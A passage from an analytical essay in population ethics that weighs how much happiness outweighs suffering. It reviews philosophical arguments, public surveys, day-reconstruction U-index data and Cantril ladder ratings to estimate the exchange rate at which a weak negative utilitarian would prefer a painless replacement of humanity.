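Mayerfeld goes further, writing that "the bliss of millions cannot justify the lifelong torture of one". Giving suffering a weight that rises but stays finite cannot guarantee this. He supports the claim partly with a thought experiment from William James. Its best-known version is Ursula Le Guin's story of Omelas, a joyful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one imprisoned child. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, doubts that our reaction to the story tells us much about how suffering weighs against happiness, because we may simply think it wrong to use a child in that way. He imagines instead that the child is in a distant country, suffering for unrelated reasons, and that Omelas would be lost only as a side effect of rescuing her. He then no longer feels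 that the city's happiness is too little to let her suffering go on. Mayerfeld says that his own reaction to James's case stays the same after a similar change.

### People not yet born

So far the happiness of future people has counted as much as the happiness of people now alive. Many philosophers reject this and accept the procreation asymmetry, the view that if a child would be miserable, that is a reason not to create it, but if it would be happy, that is no reason to create it. David Benatar defends a related claim, that the absence of pain is good even if nobody is there to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody is deprived of it. Mathison notes that this claim applies to whether someone should come into existence, and does not give pain extra weight in lives already under way.

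This sharply lowers the break-even rate, because H shrinks to the happiness of people now alive while S still includes the suffering of everyone to come. Suppose humanity would last ten generations, starting with the one alive now, each with the mix of 95 good lives and five bad ones. For simplicity, we count only the remaining part of the lives of people now alive, and assume replacement is painless. Only a tenth of the happiness then counts, so both break-even rates fall to a tenth of their former values, about 0.33 if we weight moments and 1.9 if we weight lives. At 0.33, even someone who weights happiness and suffering equally prefers replacement. Both rates fall further if humanity would have lasted longer.

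These figures assume that replacement takes away all the remaining happiness of people now alive. If those people lived out their lives as before but had no children, they would lose nothing, and the happiness of the unborn would not count. H would then be zero, and replacement would be better at every exchange rate, provided that it prevented more suffering than it caused.

Not everyone accepts the asymmetry. *Hedonic Value* (Rachels 1998) argues that the pleasure of potential people matters too. The philosopher William MacAskill also thinks that new happy lives are good, and cites a survey in which people's judgements about creating happy and unhappy lives were symmetrical. *Critique of MacAskill's “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”* objects that he passes over cases in which happy lives must make up for miserable ones. Whether they can is a separate question, since someone can think it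 good to create happy people and still deny that their happiness makes up for another person's torment. A weak negative utilitarian who gives unborn people's happiness its ordinary weight keeps the original H, and only her exchange rate limits how much misery that happiness can offset.

### Can the rate stay finite?

Weak negative utilitarianism needs a finite exchange rate between suffering and happiness, and Ord argues that one must exist. He considers a series of pains that descends from extreme agony to a pinprick in barely noticeable steps. If each pain is only finitely many times as bad as the next, agony is only finitely many times as bad as a pinprick. A happy year can outweigh a pinprick, so enough happiness can outweigh agony, unless the value of happiness has an upper limit. In a reply quoted in *Against Negative Utilitarianism*, Knutsson suggests that it might. In his example,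 happiness can never be worth more than a million units, so it could not make up for suffering that is as bad as two million. Ord had considered a limit of roughly this kind and found it very unintuitive.

Mogensen argues in the opposite direction, from two premises he finds plausible. The first is that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are just barely not worth living. The second is that enough of these slightly bad lives can outweigh any number of excellent ones. He adds a few structural assumptions, such as that any two populations can be compared and that people unaffected by a choice do not change the ranking, and uses them to extend the first premise to a single tortured life. It follows that one tortured life outweighs any number of excellent lives, because some number of slightly bad lives outweighs the excellent ones and the tortured life is worse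 than all of those. Mogensen does not say we should accept this conclusion, because it seems to favour extinction. Anyone who adds up welfare with a fixed, finite k has to reject the first premise, since on that view enough slightly bad lives always add up to something worse than torture. Ord's series of pains relies on the same assumption, that mild suffering can accumulate until it is as bad as agony. Those who find that incredible have a reason to doubt that any finite exchange rate covers the worst suffering.

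## Exchange rates that people state or defend

Psychologists have asked members of the public how much happiness it takes to outweigh suffering. Some answers are barely more than one unit of happiness per unit of suffering, others are a hundred, and some people say no amount would be enough. Much of this variation comes from how the researchers asked the question. We need to know what respondents thought they were weighing before we compare these numbers with a break-even rate.

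### Surveys about a world of 1,000 people

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked Americans to judge an imaginary world of 1,000 people. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave each 35 cents.

In Study 1a, which had 474 participants, one group read about a world where the happy people constantly feel something like falling in love and the unhappy people constantly feel something like being tortured. On average, they said 75.6% of people would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than that it did not. At that threshold, about 244 of the world's 1,000 people would live in something like constant torture. A second group read that everyone in the world alternates between the two states, and on average they said people would have to be happy 75.0% of the time.

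In Study 1b, the researchers varied the intensity of the feelings. They showed 356 participants a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) through 0 (neutral) to +100 (the best bliss imaginable), where −1 and +1 stood for very mild feelings. Each participant then judged one of four worlds, in which the happy people were either mildly or extremely happy and the unhappy people either mildly or extremely unhappy.

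Study 1c, with 278 participants, used mild good and bad feelings of equal intensity. The researchers explained that anyone in this world would judge an hour of the good experience plus an hour of the bad one to be exactly neutral overall, and that slightly more of the good would make the whole worth having. They excluded four people who rejected these assumptions.

| Study | What participants weighed | Average share happy | Happy for each unhappy |
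|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Extreme happiness and extreme suffering, people | 75.6% | 3.1 |
| 1a | Extreme happiness and extreme suffering, time | 75.0% | 3.0 |
| 1b | Extreme happiness and extreme suffering | 72.0% | 2.6 |
| 1b | Mild happiness and mild suffering | 64.6% | 1.8 |
| 1b | Mild happiness and extreme suffering | 82.0% | 4.5 |
| 1b | Extreme happiness and mild suffering | 61.9% | 1.6 |
| 1c | Equally intense mild feelings, people | 61.8% | 1.6 |
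| 1c | Equally intense mild feelings, time | 60.4% | 1.5 |

The last column divides the happy share by the unhappy share, so 75.6% becomes 75.6/24.4, or about 3.1. These ratios are not average exchange rates, even where the feelings are equally intense. If one person answers 50% and another 90%, their rates are 1 and 9, which average 5, but their average percentage is 70%, which converts to 2.3. Whenever people disagree, converting the average percentage understates the average rate, because small differences near the top of the percentage scale mean very large differences in the rate. 90% means 9 to 1, 99% means 99 to 1, and 100% means that the person would accept no suffering at all.

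The averages also combine two different groups. In Study 1c the most common answer was 51%, which a classical utilitarian should give, and 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%. The others must have averaged about 67%, or roughly two to one. An anonymous economist criticised the paper for this kind of averaging in a review for the Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research. According to Reinstein's summary of the evaluations, the economist objected that the average of people's differing moral positions may not be any actual person's view.

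Participants gave nearly the same answers about people as about time within a life, which bears on whether the extra weight belongs to moments or to whole lives. If only lives that are bad on balance got extra weight, a world in which everyone was happy 51% of the time would be good. Participants in Study 1c who wanted 60% seem to have given extra weight to bad moments, as the formula for the break-even rate does. The surveys about treating mild and severe impairments supported the opposite view. Caviola and colleagues also suspect that people replace a hard question about a population with an easier one about a single life. If so, the similar answers are weak evidence of how they would weigh one person's suffering against another's happiness.

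### More weight or more intensity?

The three-to-one ratio in Study 1a need not reflect any extra weight on suffering. The researchers point out that participants may have thought that torture involves more suffering than falling in love involves happiness. A classical utilitarian who thought torture was three times as intense as falling in love would also answer 75%.

Study 1c was designed to separate these explanations. Afterwards, 83% of participants said they had assumed equal intensity when they answered, and the result held among them alone. The researchers conclude that people do give suffering some extra weight. But 37% of participants answered 50% or 51%, compared with 19.6% when participants weighed mild feelings in Study 1b, so part of the earlier effect probably came from imagining the suffering as more intense. Study 1c used mild feelings because people can more easily imagine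 these as equally intense, so it gives no figure for agony, where many weak negative utilitarians think the extra weight should be greatest.

Three to one could still be the right rate between these two experiences. But most human feelings are milder than either, so the rate doesn't justify multiplying ordinary unhappiness by three.

### Answers that barely follow the scale

The scale in Study 1b makes it possible to check whether participants were trading amounts of happiness for amounts of suffering. If both count equally, and mild feelings have an intensity of 1 and extreme ones 100, then one extremely unhappy person cancels out 100 mildly happy people. About 99% of the population would then have to be happy, but participants asked for 82%. One extremely happy person likewise makes up for 100 mildly unhappy people, so about 1% would be enough, but participants asked for 62%.

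Taken literally, these answers imply very different exchange rates. If 82% of people are happy, there are about 4.5 people at +1 for each person at −100. So 4.5 units of happiness outweigh 100 units of suffering, and k is about 0.05. That gives suffering much less weight than happiness. If 62% are happy, there are about 1.6 people at +100 for each person at −1, and k is about 160. Different participants judged the two worlds, but the researchers recruited them in the same way, and their values can hardly have differed by a factor of more than 3,000.

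Participants may have imagined something stronger than level 1 when they read "mildly". Let m be the intensity of mild feelings, with extreme feelings at 100. A single exchange rate k fits both answers only if 100k/m is about 4.55 and mk/100 is about 1.62, which makes k about 2.7 and m about 60. Few people would call a feeling mild if it were 60% as intense as the best or worst experience imaginable. A rate of 2.7 would also require 73% of people to be happy when both feelings are mild, but participants asked for 65%.

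A simpler explanation is that many participants mostly considered how many people were happy, wanted a clear majority, and then adjusted the figure somewhat for intensity. The anonymous economist also noted that nobody had checked whether participants in Study 1b accepted the scale. A later study in the same paper used a similar scale, and 159 of its 622 recruits failed a question about how someone at level 0 would feel. Most of those 159 thought this person would be extremely unhappy, although the researchers had described the level as neutral.

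If participants were counting people, their percentages are poor estimates of k. Participants still asked for more happiness when the suffering was extreme, so intensity mattered in the expected direction. But a weak negative utilitarian cannot take 2.6 or 4.5 from these answers and multiply it by an amount of suffering measured on another scale.

### When a world becomes bad

Stijn Bruers, the Unjournal's other evaluator, objects that the researchers asked what share of people would have to be happy for the world to be positive overall, but not what share would have to be unhappy for it to be negative. Someone might call a world good only once 62% of its people are happy, and bad only once 62% are unhappy. She would be treating happiness and suffering alike, yet her answer to the researchers' question would look like an exchange rate of 1.6.

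If the transition were painless, a classical utilitarian would favour replacement as soon as unhappy people outnumbered happy people, assuming their feelings were equally intense, while her hesitation would make her wait until there were about 1.6 unhappy people for each happy one. The researchers did explain "positive" to mean that it would be better for the world to exist than not. This leaves less room for a middle zone, but only the reversed question could show whether participants had one.

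Bruers's explanation could also resolve a conflict within the paper. In Study 2a, 157 participants considered adding one person to a world of a million neutral people. They rated the change on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant neither better nor worse. Adding an extremely happy person received an average rating of 5.06 and adding an extremely unhappy one 3.08, about equally far from the midpoint. Judgements were also symmetrical in a second study, which added people to an empty world and a full one. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may judge a change to a population differently from its final state. Under either explanation, the results weaken the case for an exchange rate well above 1, although a seven-point scale is too coarse to establish that k is exactly 1.

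### Higher rates when people have to act

People demand far more happiness when they would have to cause the suffering themselves. In a 2001 review of why bad things affect people more than good things, Rozin and Royzman report informal data from 14 college students, who imagined a red button that would give one person a minute of intense pain. In one version, pressing it would also give someone else ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. In the other, it would give ten people a minute of pleasure each.

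None of the students would press it. When they were asked what number in place of ten would change their minds, in the first version nobody gave a figure below 800 minutes. In the second, all but one said no number of people would be enough.

The two versions offer the same total amount of pleasure, so a weak negative utilitarian who weights moments should treat them alike. The students answered them differently, which suggests that they were not using one exchange rate. Some may have thought it wrong to hurt a stranger for other people's enjoyment, which is a reason not to press the button even if happiness and suffering count equally. With only 14 students, the figure of 800 is at most a hint that some people would require a very large amount of pleasure to outweigh suffering.

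Caviola's team found a similar jump in a pilot study. According to Contestabile, the team described a new world with ten people who generally suffer and asked how many generally happy people it would also need before participants would push a button to create it. The median answer was 1,000, or 100 happy people for each suffering one. The pilot had 172 participants, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*.

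Contestabile suggests that people who imagine themselves as responsible for a world feel more empathy with those who suffer in it. But responsibility isn't part of the question, so this explanation of the high answers is a guess. The pilot also differed from Study 1a in other ways. Its participants gave a number of people instead of a percentage, and they weren't told how intense the happiness and suffering were. The researchers acknowledge that the framing could explain part of the difference.

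Contestabile also doubts that a moral rule against causing harm explains the result, because participants did name a number of happy people that would be enough. But such a rule need not be absolute. Someone can think it wrong to create suffering for modest benefits and still make an exception for large enough ones.

Using these answers to argue for replacement is risky because the participants were deciding whether to create a world, while humanity already exists. Someone who would create a world only if it had at least 100 happy people for each suffering one might be just as reluctant to end a world that falls short of that ratio. In *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*, Althaus expects answers to change if the wording of a question is changed from "creating" a world to "preserving" one.

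Some people also refuse to name a rate when only their own lives are at stake. In 2015, the essayist Brian Tomasik asked 99 people whether they would accept a minute of extreme suffering in return for extra happy years of life. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, about 45% said no number of years would persuade them. Even someone who accepted the minute for one extra year would get about 350,000 waking minutes of happiness in return, though most of that happiness would be much less intense than the suffering. A rule against harming others cannot explain the refusals, but fear of the pain might. It is also hard to know how many people would still refuse if they were about to die.

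### Rates that change with the size of the population

The break-even formula assumes that each additional happy person adds as much value as the last. In another of the Caviola studies, however, many participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but not 10 billion to 1 billion. Their preference for smaller unhappy populations, by contrast, grew stronger as the numbers rose. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that people with these preferences would put much more weight on preventing a vast unhappy population than on creating a vast happy one.

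On such a view, a rate someone states for 1,000 people could be far too low for a future with trillions. However, some participants seem to have worried about overcrowding, even though the researchers had told them resources and space would not be a problem. Their dislike of very large happy populations may therefore have little to do with the value of happiness.

### What defenders of extra weight propose

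Several writers give priority to suffering without fixing an exchange rate. In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) ranks reducing extreme suffering far above other aims, including happiness, knowledge and love. His ranking doesn't specify how much ordinary happiness it takes to outweigh ordinary suffering, such as a cold or a dull week at work.

In *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?*, Tomasik (2015) gives two reasons for prioritizing suffering. Like Mathison, he thinks the worst pains of evolved animals tend to be more intense than their greatest pleasures, which would matter to a classical utilitarian too. He adds that a pleasure as intense as the worst pain might still matter less morally, because preventing suffering is urgent in a way that creating happiness is not. Only the second reason raises the exchange rate, and it doesn't imply a specific rate.

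*Against Negative Utilitarianism* lists Tomasik and Knutsson among the defenders of lexical threshold views. If that is right, no finite value of k describes their position on the worst suffering.

*Utilitarian Exchange Rates* considers whether a person could instead base her exchange rate on the trades she would accept in her own life. She might seem negative-leaning simply because she would accept only a little suffering for a lot of happiness. She might also expect to be too optimistic when imagining such trades, and adjust her rate to compensate.

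Even one person may not have a single exchange rate. Althaus imagines someone called Anna, who would accept a minute of torture only for many years of a flourishing life, but would accept a week of depression for just one hour of such a life. The first trade implies an enormous exchange rate, while the second implies less than a hundredth of an hour of flourishing for each hour of depression. Neither rate would work for an estimate of the human future that lumped torture and depression together.

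Althaus therefore proposes giving people about thirty different dilemmas and checking whether those who demand the most happiness in some also demand the most in others. If they do, the idea of a general exchange rate has some psychological basis, even without a common unit. In Study 1a, a small test of this kind, people who were less willing to relive their worst day to relive their best also tended to want a happier world. The correlation was only −0.11, so one answer accounted for about 1% of the variation in the other. Althaus uses a ratio of 100 to 1 to illustrate a high rate, but he does not recommend it.

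Reinstein looked for follow-up research to the Caviola studies and found none. Contestabile, who last revised his paper in 2026, still uses factors of 1.5 to 3 from those studies to reweight world survey data, though he calls for a more representative study across several countries.

Study 1c, the best evidence about equally intense feelings, supports a modest extra weight on mild suffering but does not rule out a much higher weight on agony. In the earlier example, where the break-even rate was 5, people with rates of 1.5 or 3 would want humanity to continue, while someone with a rate of 100 would prefer replacement.

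| Source | Question asked | Rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caviola and colleagues, Study 1a | How much extreme happiness makes up for torture-like suffering? | About 3 | Torture may be more intense than falling in love |
| Caviola and colleagues, Study 1b | The same, with varied intensity | 2.6 for extreme feelings, 1.8 for mild ones | Answers barely follow the intensity scale |
| Caviola and colleagues, Study 1c | The same, with equally intense mild feelings | 1.5 to 1.6 | No reversed question, and no figure for agony |
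| Caviola and colleagues, Study 2a | How much better or worse is a world with one more person? | About 1 | Coarse seven-point scale |
| Caviola's pilot, quoted by Contestabile | How many happy people before you create a world with ten who suffer? | 100 (median) | Concerns an act, with no stated intensities |
| Rozin and Royzman | How much pleasure for others would justify a minute of pain? | At least 800, or no finite rate | 14 students, who may have objected to causing harm |
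| Tomasik's survey, reported by the Center for Reducing Suffering | How many happy years for a minute of extreme suffering? | No finite rate for about 45% | 99 people, judging only their own lives |
| Vinding | What matters most? | A priority on extreme suffering, with no number | Leaves milder suffering open |
| Tomasik | Are happiness and suffering symmetric? | Greater urgency for suffering, with no number | Does not say how much greater |

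## Estimates from moment-to-moment feelings

If the transition is painless, the break-even rate is H/S, the ratio of happiness to suffering in human lives. Researchers can estimate this ratio by asking people how they feel at many ordinary moments and counting how many are bad. The method suits a weak negative utilitarian who gives extra weight to moments of suffering, not only to lives that are bad as a whole.

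### How researchers record feelings

In experience sampling, people carry a small computer or a phone that prompts them several times a day. Each time, they record where they are, what they are doing and who is with them, and rate how strongly they feel happy, angry, tired and so on. Because they report feelings as they have them, their answers depend little on memory. But the method is expensive, and few people in a large random sample would put up with the interruptions.

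The Day Reconstruction Method replaces the prompts with a diary of the previous day. Participants divide the day into episodes, such as driving to work or having lunch with a friend, and note when each began and ended. They then rate each feeling during each episode from 0 (not at all) to 6 (very strong) (Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues, 2007, *National Time Accounting*).

Going through the day in order helps people recall what happened instead of relying on general beliefs about how an activity ought to feel. When women in Texas rated how much they liked 13 activities in general, childcare came second, but it came ninth for enjoyment in the diaries of other Texas women. Both the diaries and experience sampling also show tiredness falling until about noon and then rising, a pattern few people would guess.

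To get a national estimate, Krueger's team had Gallup telephone 3,982 Americans in the summer of 2006. After each person had described the previous day, a computer picked three 15-minute periods from it at random. The person then rated how happy, interested, tired, stressed and sad they had felt during each period, and how much pain they had been in.

### The U-index

The U-index is the share of waking time that a person or group spends in unpleasant episodes. An episode counts as unpleasant if the strongest negative feeling is rated higher than the strongest positive one. If someone rates happiness at 4 and stress at 5 during a half-hour drive, the whole half hour counts as unpleasant. If she rates both at 4, none of it does.

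In the telephone survey, Krueger and colleagues compared happiness with stress, sadness and pain, and found a U-index of 18.6%. The index was 26.9% during paid work, 9.7% during meals and 7.4% during sport and exercise. People with household incomes below $30,000 spent 22.5% of their time in an unpleasant state, while those with incomes above $100,000 spent 15.7%.

The French figure comes from one city, Rennes, where 820 women filled in day reconstruction diaries in 2005. In Columbus, Ohio, 810 women did the same. The U-index, calculated by comparing happiness with stress, depression and anger, was 18.8% in Columbus and 16% in Rennes.

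The choice of feelings affects these results. In the telephone survey, someone absorbed in difficult work might rate interest at 6, stress at 4 and happiness at 3. Her time would count as unpleasant because stress exceeds happiness and interest isn't counted as a positive feeling. But the survey also omitted anger, loneliness and boredom, so it could miss some unpleasant time. The results also depend on how many negative feelings must exceed happiness. When Krueger's team required at least two, the U-index fell to 10.1% in Columbus and 7.4% in Rennes.

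### From unpleasant time to a break-even rate

Let u be the share of waking time that is unpleasant, and let r be the average intensity of unpleasant moments divided by the average intensity of pleasant ones. If a pleasant hour contains one unit of happiness on average, an unpleasant hour contains r units of suffering. Each waking hour then adds 1 − u units of happiness and u × r units of suffering on average. With a painless transition, the break-even rate is

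k* = (1 − u)/(u × r).

Both American figures round to 19%.

| Share of time that is unpleasant (u) | k* if r = 1 | k* if r = 2 | k* if r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (Columbus, at least two negative feelings above happiness) | 8.9 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| 16% (Rennes) | 5.3 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 19% (United States) | 4.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

A weak negative utilitarian would prefer a painless replacement when k × r is greater than (1 − u)/u, which is about 4.3 for the American figure. With an exchange rate of 1.5, roughly what Americans gave for mild feelings of equal intensity, they would prefer replacement only if unpleasant moments were more than 2.8 times as intense as pleasant ones. At a rate of 3, unpleasant moments would have to be more than 1.4 times as intense. At a rate of 10, they would prefer replacement even if unpleasant moments were only half as intense.

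She should make sure that her exchange rate doesn't already include a difference in intensity. The rate of 3 from the survey about torture and falling in love may include one, so multiplying it by an r of 2 could count the same difference twice.

People also differ greatly from the average. For the fifth of women in Columbus with the most unpleasant time, 57.5% of the day was unpleasant. They accounted for about 60% of all the unpleasant time in the sample, and the other women averaged only about 9%. If r is 1, the break-even rate is about 0.7 for the worst-off fifth and about 10 for everyone else. But each woman described a single day, so some of the worst-off fifth may just have had a bad day. We therefore can't infer from these figures how many people have lives that are bad on the whole.

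### How intense are the unpleasant moments?

The U-index cannot supply r, because its inventors designed it to avoid measuring intensity. One person may rate a feeling 5 when another would rate the same feeling 3. Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues explain in *Rejoinder* (2009) that this doesn't matter for the U-index as long as each person uses the scale in the same way for good and bad feelings. Each person only has to know which of her feelings is strongest at the time.

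The economist William Nordhaus objects even to this, arguing that nobody can compare the strength of a pain with the strength of a pleasure because emotions have no natural zero and no unit. Krueger and colleagues reply that if people can tell that one thing hurts more than another, they should also be able to tell whether a situation is more painful than pleasant. A runner can report that his happiness is stronger than his pain when he jogs, but that his pain was stronger when he sprained his ankle. This is a good defence of u, which needs only a ranking. To estimate r, we would have to know how much stronger one feeling is than the other, so the doubts about a common scale for happiness and suffering still fully apply.

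If we treat the ratings as amounts anyway, r could be at most about 1.5, and the break-even rate would be at least 2.9. This is because no negative feeling can score above 6, while happiness averaged 4.13 across all the moments in the telephone survey and was presumably higher in the pleasant ones.

That limit may come from the questionnaire more than from people's feelings. A person with a bad migraine and a person with severe burns might both answer 6, even if the burns are many times more painful. The ratings also shift with the order of the questions. Average happiness was 4.35 when interviewers asked about it first and 3.99 when they asked about it last, though the order made no significant difference to the U-index.

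William MacAskill gives a reason to think that simple counts understate suffering. In the end notes to *What We Owe The Future*, he discusses a survey in which 74% of respondents had more positive than negative feelings the day before, and 18% had more negative ones. The researchers asked yes-or-no questions about smiling or laughing, enjoyment, worry, sadness, depression and anger. MacAskill points out that it takes much less for people to smile or laugh once in a day than to say they felt depressed. If he is right, a "yes" to a negative question reflects a stronger feeling, on average, than a "yes" to a positive one, and the ratio of 74 to 18 makes the balance look better than it is. This doesn't show that r is greater than 1 for the U-index, which compares ratings of strength instead of counting answers.

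Another difficulty is that most moments contain both good and bad feelings. In the telephone survey, stress averaged 1.53, pain 0.88 and sadness 0.66. Even if people had rated stress at 6 in every unpleasant moment, those moments would account for only about 1.1 of the 1.53. So at least a quarter of the stress must have occurred in moments that the U-index counts as pleasant.

A weak negative utilitarian who gives extra weight to every bad feeling has to count that stress too. If we again treat the ratings as amounts, we could add the three negative averages to get 3.07, for a ratio of happiness to suffering of about 1.3, or take their mean, 1.02, for a ratio of about 4. The choice depends on whether someone who is equally stressed, sad and in pain suffers three times as much as someone who is only stressed. When happiness exceeds suffering overall, ignoring the bad feelings in happy moments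 raises the break-even rate, as does subtracting suffering from happiness within whole lives.

The ratings may also miss some kinds of happiness. The economist George Loewenstein believes that much of what makes life worthwhile is a sense of fulfilment that does not show up in momentary happiness. For a utilitarian who counts only experiences, fulfilment matters only when someone feels it. But people may feel it without calling themselves happy, for instance while looking after a sick child, and the survey would then understate H. Krueger and colleagues accept that their method leaves out meaning and fulfilment, but maintain that it captures a good deal of what makes life miserable, "if not what makes it worthwhile".

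### Moments people would skip

Another approach is to ask people whether they would rather skip an experience. The psychologists Killingsworth, Stewart and Greene did this in a study that MacAskill describes in *What We Owe the Future*. According to critter.blog's *40% of the average life isn’t worth living*, they contacted 8,500 people at random times of day and asked what they were doing and how long it would last. Participants then said whether they would jump forward to the end of the activity if this had no negative consequences. Someone who skipped making tea, for example, would immediately find herself drinking it.

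On average, people chose to skip 40% of their waking time, about twice the American U-index. If the skipped moments are as intense as the kept ones, the break-even rate is 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. If they are half as intense, the rate is 3. If they are twice as intense, the rate is 0.75, and even a classical utilitarian would prefer a painless replacement.

The researchers also tried to find out whether people would, on balance, skip their entire lives. Astral Codex Ten reports that about 12% would, though its author says he doesn't entirely understand the study. For the rest, the experiences they would keep seem to outweigh the ones they would skip. If someone would skip 40% of her time but still keep her life as a whole, the skipped moments can be at most 1.5 times as bad, on average, as the others are good. Her break-even rate is therefore above 1, but we can't tell how far above.

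Applying an exchange rate to a judgement like this could also weight suffering twice, because a person who decides that her life is worth having has presumably already weighted her suffering.

In 2022, MacAskill cited the study as unpublished, and it doesn't seem to have appeared in a journal since. Without a full account of the method, outsiders cannot check who took part or how the researchers combined their answers.

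People may also want to skip moments that aren't bad. critter.blog assumes that anything people would skip is worse than nothing, and calculates that an American adult would skip about 23 years of life. But a person looking forward to dinner may want to skip a mildly pleasant afternoon because she is thinking about the meal rather than the hours she would lose. Someone in a queue may just be bored, yet her answer counts as much as that of a person in agony, since both only say yes.

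Some people would also refuse to skip painful experiences. A man sitting beside his dying mother may feel more grief than anything else, yet want to be there for every minute. A utilitarian who counts only feelings would include his grief in S, but in the skipping study that time would count as worth having.

If much of the skipped time is dull rather than painful, we can reconcile the study with the U-index. Suppose 19% of waking time is unpleasant, 21% is neutral and counts toward neither total, and the remaining 60% is pleasant. The break-even rate is then 0.60/0.19, or about 3.2, if pleasant and unpleasant moments are equally intense, and about 1.6 if the unpleasant ones are twice as intense. Using the U-index alone gives 4.3 and 2.1, because every moment that isn't unpleasant then counts as a gain. These numbers are illustrative, since the two studies had different participants.

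### Who is missing

The telephone survey sampled Americans aged 15 and over, and only 37% of those selected completed it. The women in Columbus and Rennes had to travel to a central location on a weekday evening. Such methods are unlikely to reach people in intensive care, prisons or war zones, or anyone in too much pain to answer questions. If these people suffer more often or more intensely than the participants did, the true u or r is higher, and the break-even rate lower, than the survey-based estimates.

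Serious illness does not always make daily life miserable, however. Krueger and colleagues cite an experience-sampling study of people on dialysis, whose average mood was not significantly different from that of a matched comparison group. They also report that a month after being paralysed in an accident, people are already in a fairly good mood more than half the time. We therefore can't assume everyone with a grave illness or disability would lower the break-even rate. But patients well enough to answer prompts all day may not be typical of those with the worst pain.

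Leaving out young children could bias the result in either direction, depending on how their play and excitement compare with their fear and distress. The Columbus and Rennes diaries also leave out holidays, because researchers could not interview people who were away from home. This probably makes the break-even rate too low, but the effect is small. Krueger's team calculated that if the U-index is ten points lower on holiday, the 21 extra days of holiday that the French women reported would lower their U-index by only about 0.6 points.

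The data also exclude most of humanity, since the diaries and telephone interviews come from two rich countries. Among Americans, the break-even rate at r = 1 is about 3.4 for the lowest income group and 5.4 for the highest. People in much poorer countries might have an even lower rate, but a comparison within the United States can't establish this, because people may get used to their circumstances and judge them against their neighbours'.

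The data are also about twenty years old, though changes in how people spend their time may not have affected the result much. When Krueger and colleagues applied the 2006 ratings to older American time diaries, the U-index fell only from 20.1% in 1965 to 19.6% in 2005. That calculation assumes each activity felt the same throughout, so it would miss a general rise in stress or loneliness.

The people in the worst pain could affect the estimate most, even if there are few of them. Suppose the American figures, with r = 1, hold for 98% of humanity, while the other 2% spend four-fifths of their waking time in suffering that is five times as intense. The break-even rate then falls from 4.3 to about 3. If their suffering is fifty times as intense, the rate falls to about 0.8, so even someone who gives suffering no extra weight would prefer a painless replacement.

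## Estimates from how people rate their lives

Diaries and telephone interviews show how people feel from moment to moment, but mostly in a few rich countries. The best available worldwide data come from asking people to rate their lives overall. To calculate a ratio of happiness to suffering, H/S, from these ratings, we must decide which rating is neither good nor bad. Lowering that neutral point by one step can more than triple the break-even rate.

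### The Cantril ladder

People answering the Cantril ladder question imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best, and say which step they feel they stand on now. The polling company Gallup typically puts this question to more than 100,000 people in over 140 countries each year, according to Our World in Data's *Self-reported life satisfaction* (2026). Gallup interviews around a thousand adults per country, face to face in poorer countries and by telephone in richer ones, and reweights the answers when necessary to match the population (*Inequality of wellbeing*).

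Contestabile reproduces the worldwide results for 2005 to mid-2011 from the *World Happiness Report* edited by Helliwell, Layard and Sachs (2012). The shares take account of each country's population aged 15 and over.

| Step | Share of people | Share on this step or lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 4.7% | 8.9% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 18.4% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 30.9% |
| 5 | 26.2% | 57.1% |
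| 6 | 14.7% | 71.8% |
| 7 | 11.9% | 83.7% |
| 8 | 9.7% | 93.4% |
| 9 | 3.3% | 96.7% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 100% |

The average is 5.3. About 43% of people placed themselves above step 5, 31% below it, and more than a quarter on it.

Later averages are similar. The World Database of Happiness' *Study Helliwell et al. (2016)* lists a world average of 5.35. According to Contestabile, the average fell to 5.1 by 2019 and recovered to 5.4 for 2023–2025, the period that the 2026 *World Happiness Report* covers. In that report's chapter *International evidence on happiness and social media*, Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues (2026) find that people under 25 are happier than in 2006–2010 in 85 of 136 countries, but that the ratings of people under 25 in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have fallen by an average of 0.86 points.

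We cannot calculate H/S from an average, because we need to know how many people are below the neutral point and how far below it they are. We therefore use the older distribution here.

### From ratings to a break-even rate

Suppose we treat the distance from the neutral point as an amount of welfare. If the neutral point is 5, a person on step 7 contributes 2 units of happiness and a person on step 3 contributes 2 units of suffering. Suppose also that the transition is painless and that today's ratings are typical of the human future. For every 100 people, we then get:

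- **Happiness:** (14.7 × 1) + (11.9 × 2) + (9.7 × 3) + (3.3 × 4) + (3.3 × 5) = 97.3
- **Suffering:** (12.5 × 1) + (9.5 × 2) + (4.7 × 3) + (2.5 × 4) + (1.7 × 5) = 64.1

The break-even rate is 97.3/64.1, or about 1.5. The same calculation with other neutral points gives very different rates.

| Neutral point | People below it | Happiness | Suffering | Break-even rate k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3 | 57.1% | 84.4 | 81.2 | 1.04 |
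| 5 | 30.9% | 97.3 | 64.1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 18.4% | 166.4 | 33.2 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 8.9% | 248.0 | 14.8 | 17 |
| 2 | 4.2% | 339.1 | 5.9 | 57 |

The rate changes so quickly because lowering the neutral point both increases total happiness and reduces total suffering. Moving it from 5 to 4 means that people on step 5 count as mildly happy instead of neutral, and people on step 4 no longer count as suffering. Total happiness rises by 71% and total suffering falls by almost half. At a neutral point of 0, nobody can report a bad life, so painless replacement is worse at every exchange rate.

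At an exchange rate of 2, painless replacement comes out better only if the neutral point is above about 4.8. For rates of 3, 10 and 100, the thresholds are about 4.4, 3.4 and 1.5.

Small changes in the ratings can also change the break-even rate noticeably if the neutral point is near the average. If everyone's rating had moved with the world average, the break-even rate at a neutral point of 5 would have been about 1.1 in 2019 and would be about 1.6 now.

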